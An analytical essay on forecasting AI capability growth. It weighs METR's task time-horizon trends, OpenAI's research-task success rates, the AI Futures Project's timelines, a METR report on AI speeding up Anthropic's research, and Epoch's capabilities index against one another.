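If the reanalysis counts calendar months, its straight line implies a horizon of roughly 21 hours in November 2026. The working-week horizon reported in later results is about twice that, which is mild evidence for a steeper curve but within METR's usual margin of error. The evidence against an early plateau is stronger. The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues has its inflection point in June 2025, when the longest horizons were between two and four hours, so it should have levelled off well below ten hours. A later plateau is still possible.

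In the reanalysis, the straight-line forecast date for one-month tasks moves from September 2028 to October 2030 if a system must succeed on 80 percent of randomly chosen tasks of that length. This result is less secure, because a statistician who works with METR used a similar method and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the reanalysis had put them far lower. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

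### From test tasks to paid work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier work and have answers that a program can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that tasks so unlike ordinary work show almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He points out that none involves cooperating or competing with anyone else, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences and has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

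Training may widen the difference. METR notes that companies can use any automatically scored task to train a model through reinforcement learning. Models therefore get much more practice on problems like those in the test than on work whose quality takes months to judge.

OpenAI has since published figures for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help.

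| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's logistic curve to these percentages, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months. If that rate continued, the horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks would reach one working month around the middle of 2029, nearly two years later than METR's latest rate implies for test tasks. The calculation uses only four numbers, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October.

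The figures contradict Witkin's strongest claim, because success on real tasks rose quickly during the same months that success on tests did. They also support the critics who say the test overstates the level. A working week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours.

Naam makes this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. Faisal reports Naam's results as about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes, after an adjustment, at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. A constant 41-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 5.4 doublings, or a little under two years at the middle rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, real work has a longer doubling time, and the delay increases with the distance to the threshold. His evidence that the gap is growing covers only June to October.

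METR's November update included a few tasks that require judgement, one of which was to design tests of AI that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. This is progress, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

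It is also unclear what the longest horizons would mean. People usually do a three-year project with colleagues and a manager, and they change the plan as they learn. METR has no tasks in which a system works with a person over many exchanges, so it can't say whether a system with a three-year horizon could do such a project alone or only with the usual supervision. Forecasters who use a threshold of 125 years extend the scale far beyond any task that METR has timed or could time.

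### How fast the doublings shorten

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses METR's trend to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. One parameter in its model sets how much longer or shorter each doubling takes than the one before. In January 2026, METR noted that varying this parameter alone across plausible values moved the forecast between 2028 and 2050.

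A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and the next doubling takes 131 days. A horizon of 125 working years would then be 12.6 doublings away.

| Time for each later doubling | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 percent longer than the last | March 2035 |
| The same | May 2031 |
| 10 percent shorter | July 2029 |
| 20 percent shorter | July 2028 |

The same choice hardly affects forecasts for a nearby threshold. The horizon reaches one working month in 2027, at dates only a few weeks apart, whether each doubling takes 10 percent more or 10 percent less time than the last. An accurate forecast for one month therefore may not show which of the later dates is right.

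The main theoretical argument for acceleration is that a machine able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never becomes infinite, so at some point the doubling time must shrink. The argument is sound if such a machine is possible, but it doesn't show when the shrinking would begin. The doubling time could lengthen first if growth in effective compute slows as companies approach the limits of their budgets.

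The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, shortened the group's forecasts. All its authors now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, the earliest forecast among them gave a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo: "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

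The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their central estimate that, on the company's version of a combined capability index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the change to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible.

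This is directly relevant to the number used in the AI Futures model. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, each doubling should take less time than the last. The report is stronger evidence than this theoretical argument because it describes a feedback loop that METR thinks has already started.

The evidence still comes from one company and about one year. The result also depends a good deal on unreleased models, which METR's researchers could examine. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump in the spring and no lasting change in pace. METR's horizons for public models fit that more cautious reading, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is only about a fifth faster than the 131 days of the January revision.

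The public version of the report also leaves out much of its basis. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic had METR's analysis of the bottlenecks removed. Staff using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models improved only about twice as fast. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or other parts of the research, such as waiting for experiments to run, already limit the pace. If such limits exist, further productivity gains will shorten the doubling time less than the first ones did.

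Mowshowitz had expected such a result and changed his forecast only slightly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at not far below 50 percent and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can produce very different dates.

### Epoch AI's index and Erdil's forecast

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, is another way to measure the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI calculates it with the kind of model that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above that trend. The previous record was 169, for GPT-6 Astra, and a five-point gain takes a little over four months at the earlier rate. On 17 November, Epoch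 AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

Two models above the line are weak evidence of a faster trend. If all the leading companies sped up as much as METR estimates for Anthropic, the best score on the index would rise by about 27 points a year instead of 14, and a year of results should be enough to distinguish these rates.

The index alone can't be used to forecast a date, because its points don't translate into hours or money and nobody knows what score a system would need to replace a researcher. METR's horizon is less precise, but it has units that people can compare with a job.

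The researcher Ege Erdil expects transformative AI later than the AI Futures Project's forecasters do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave at least a 35 percent chance of a similar outcome before 2028. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

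No simple extension of METR's trend gives a date as late as 2040. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would double about 37 more times before then, and it would pass 125 working years after the first 13 doublings. A forecaster who expects full automation in 2040 must think that growth will slow a great deal, or that very long horizons on test tasks will still leave much human work undone. METR's comparisons give some support to the second possibility. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and in early 2026 METR put the horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.
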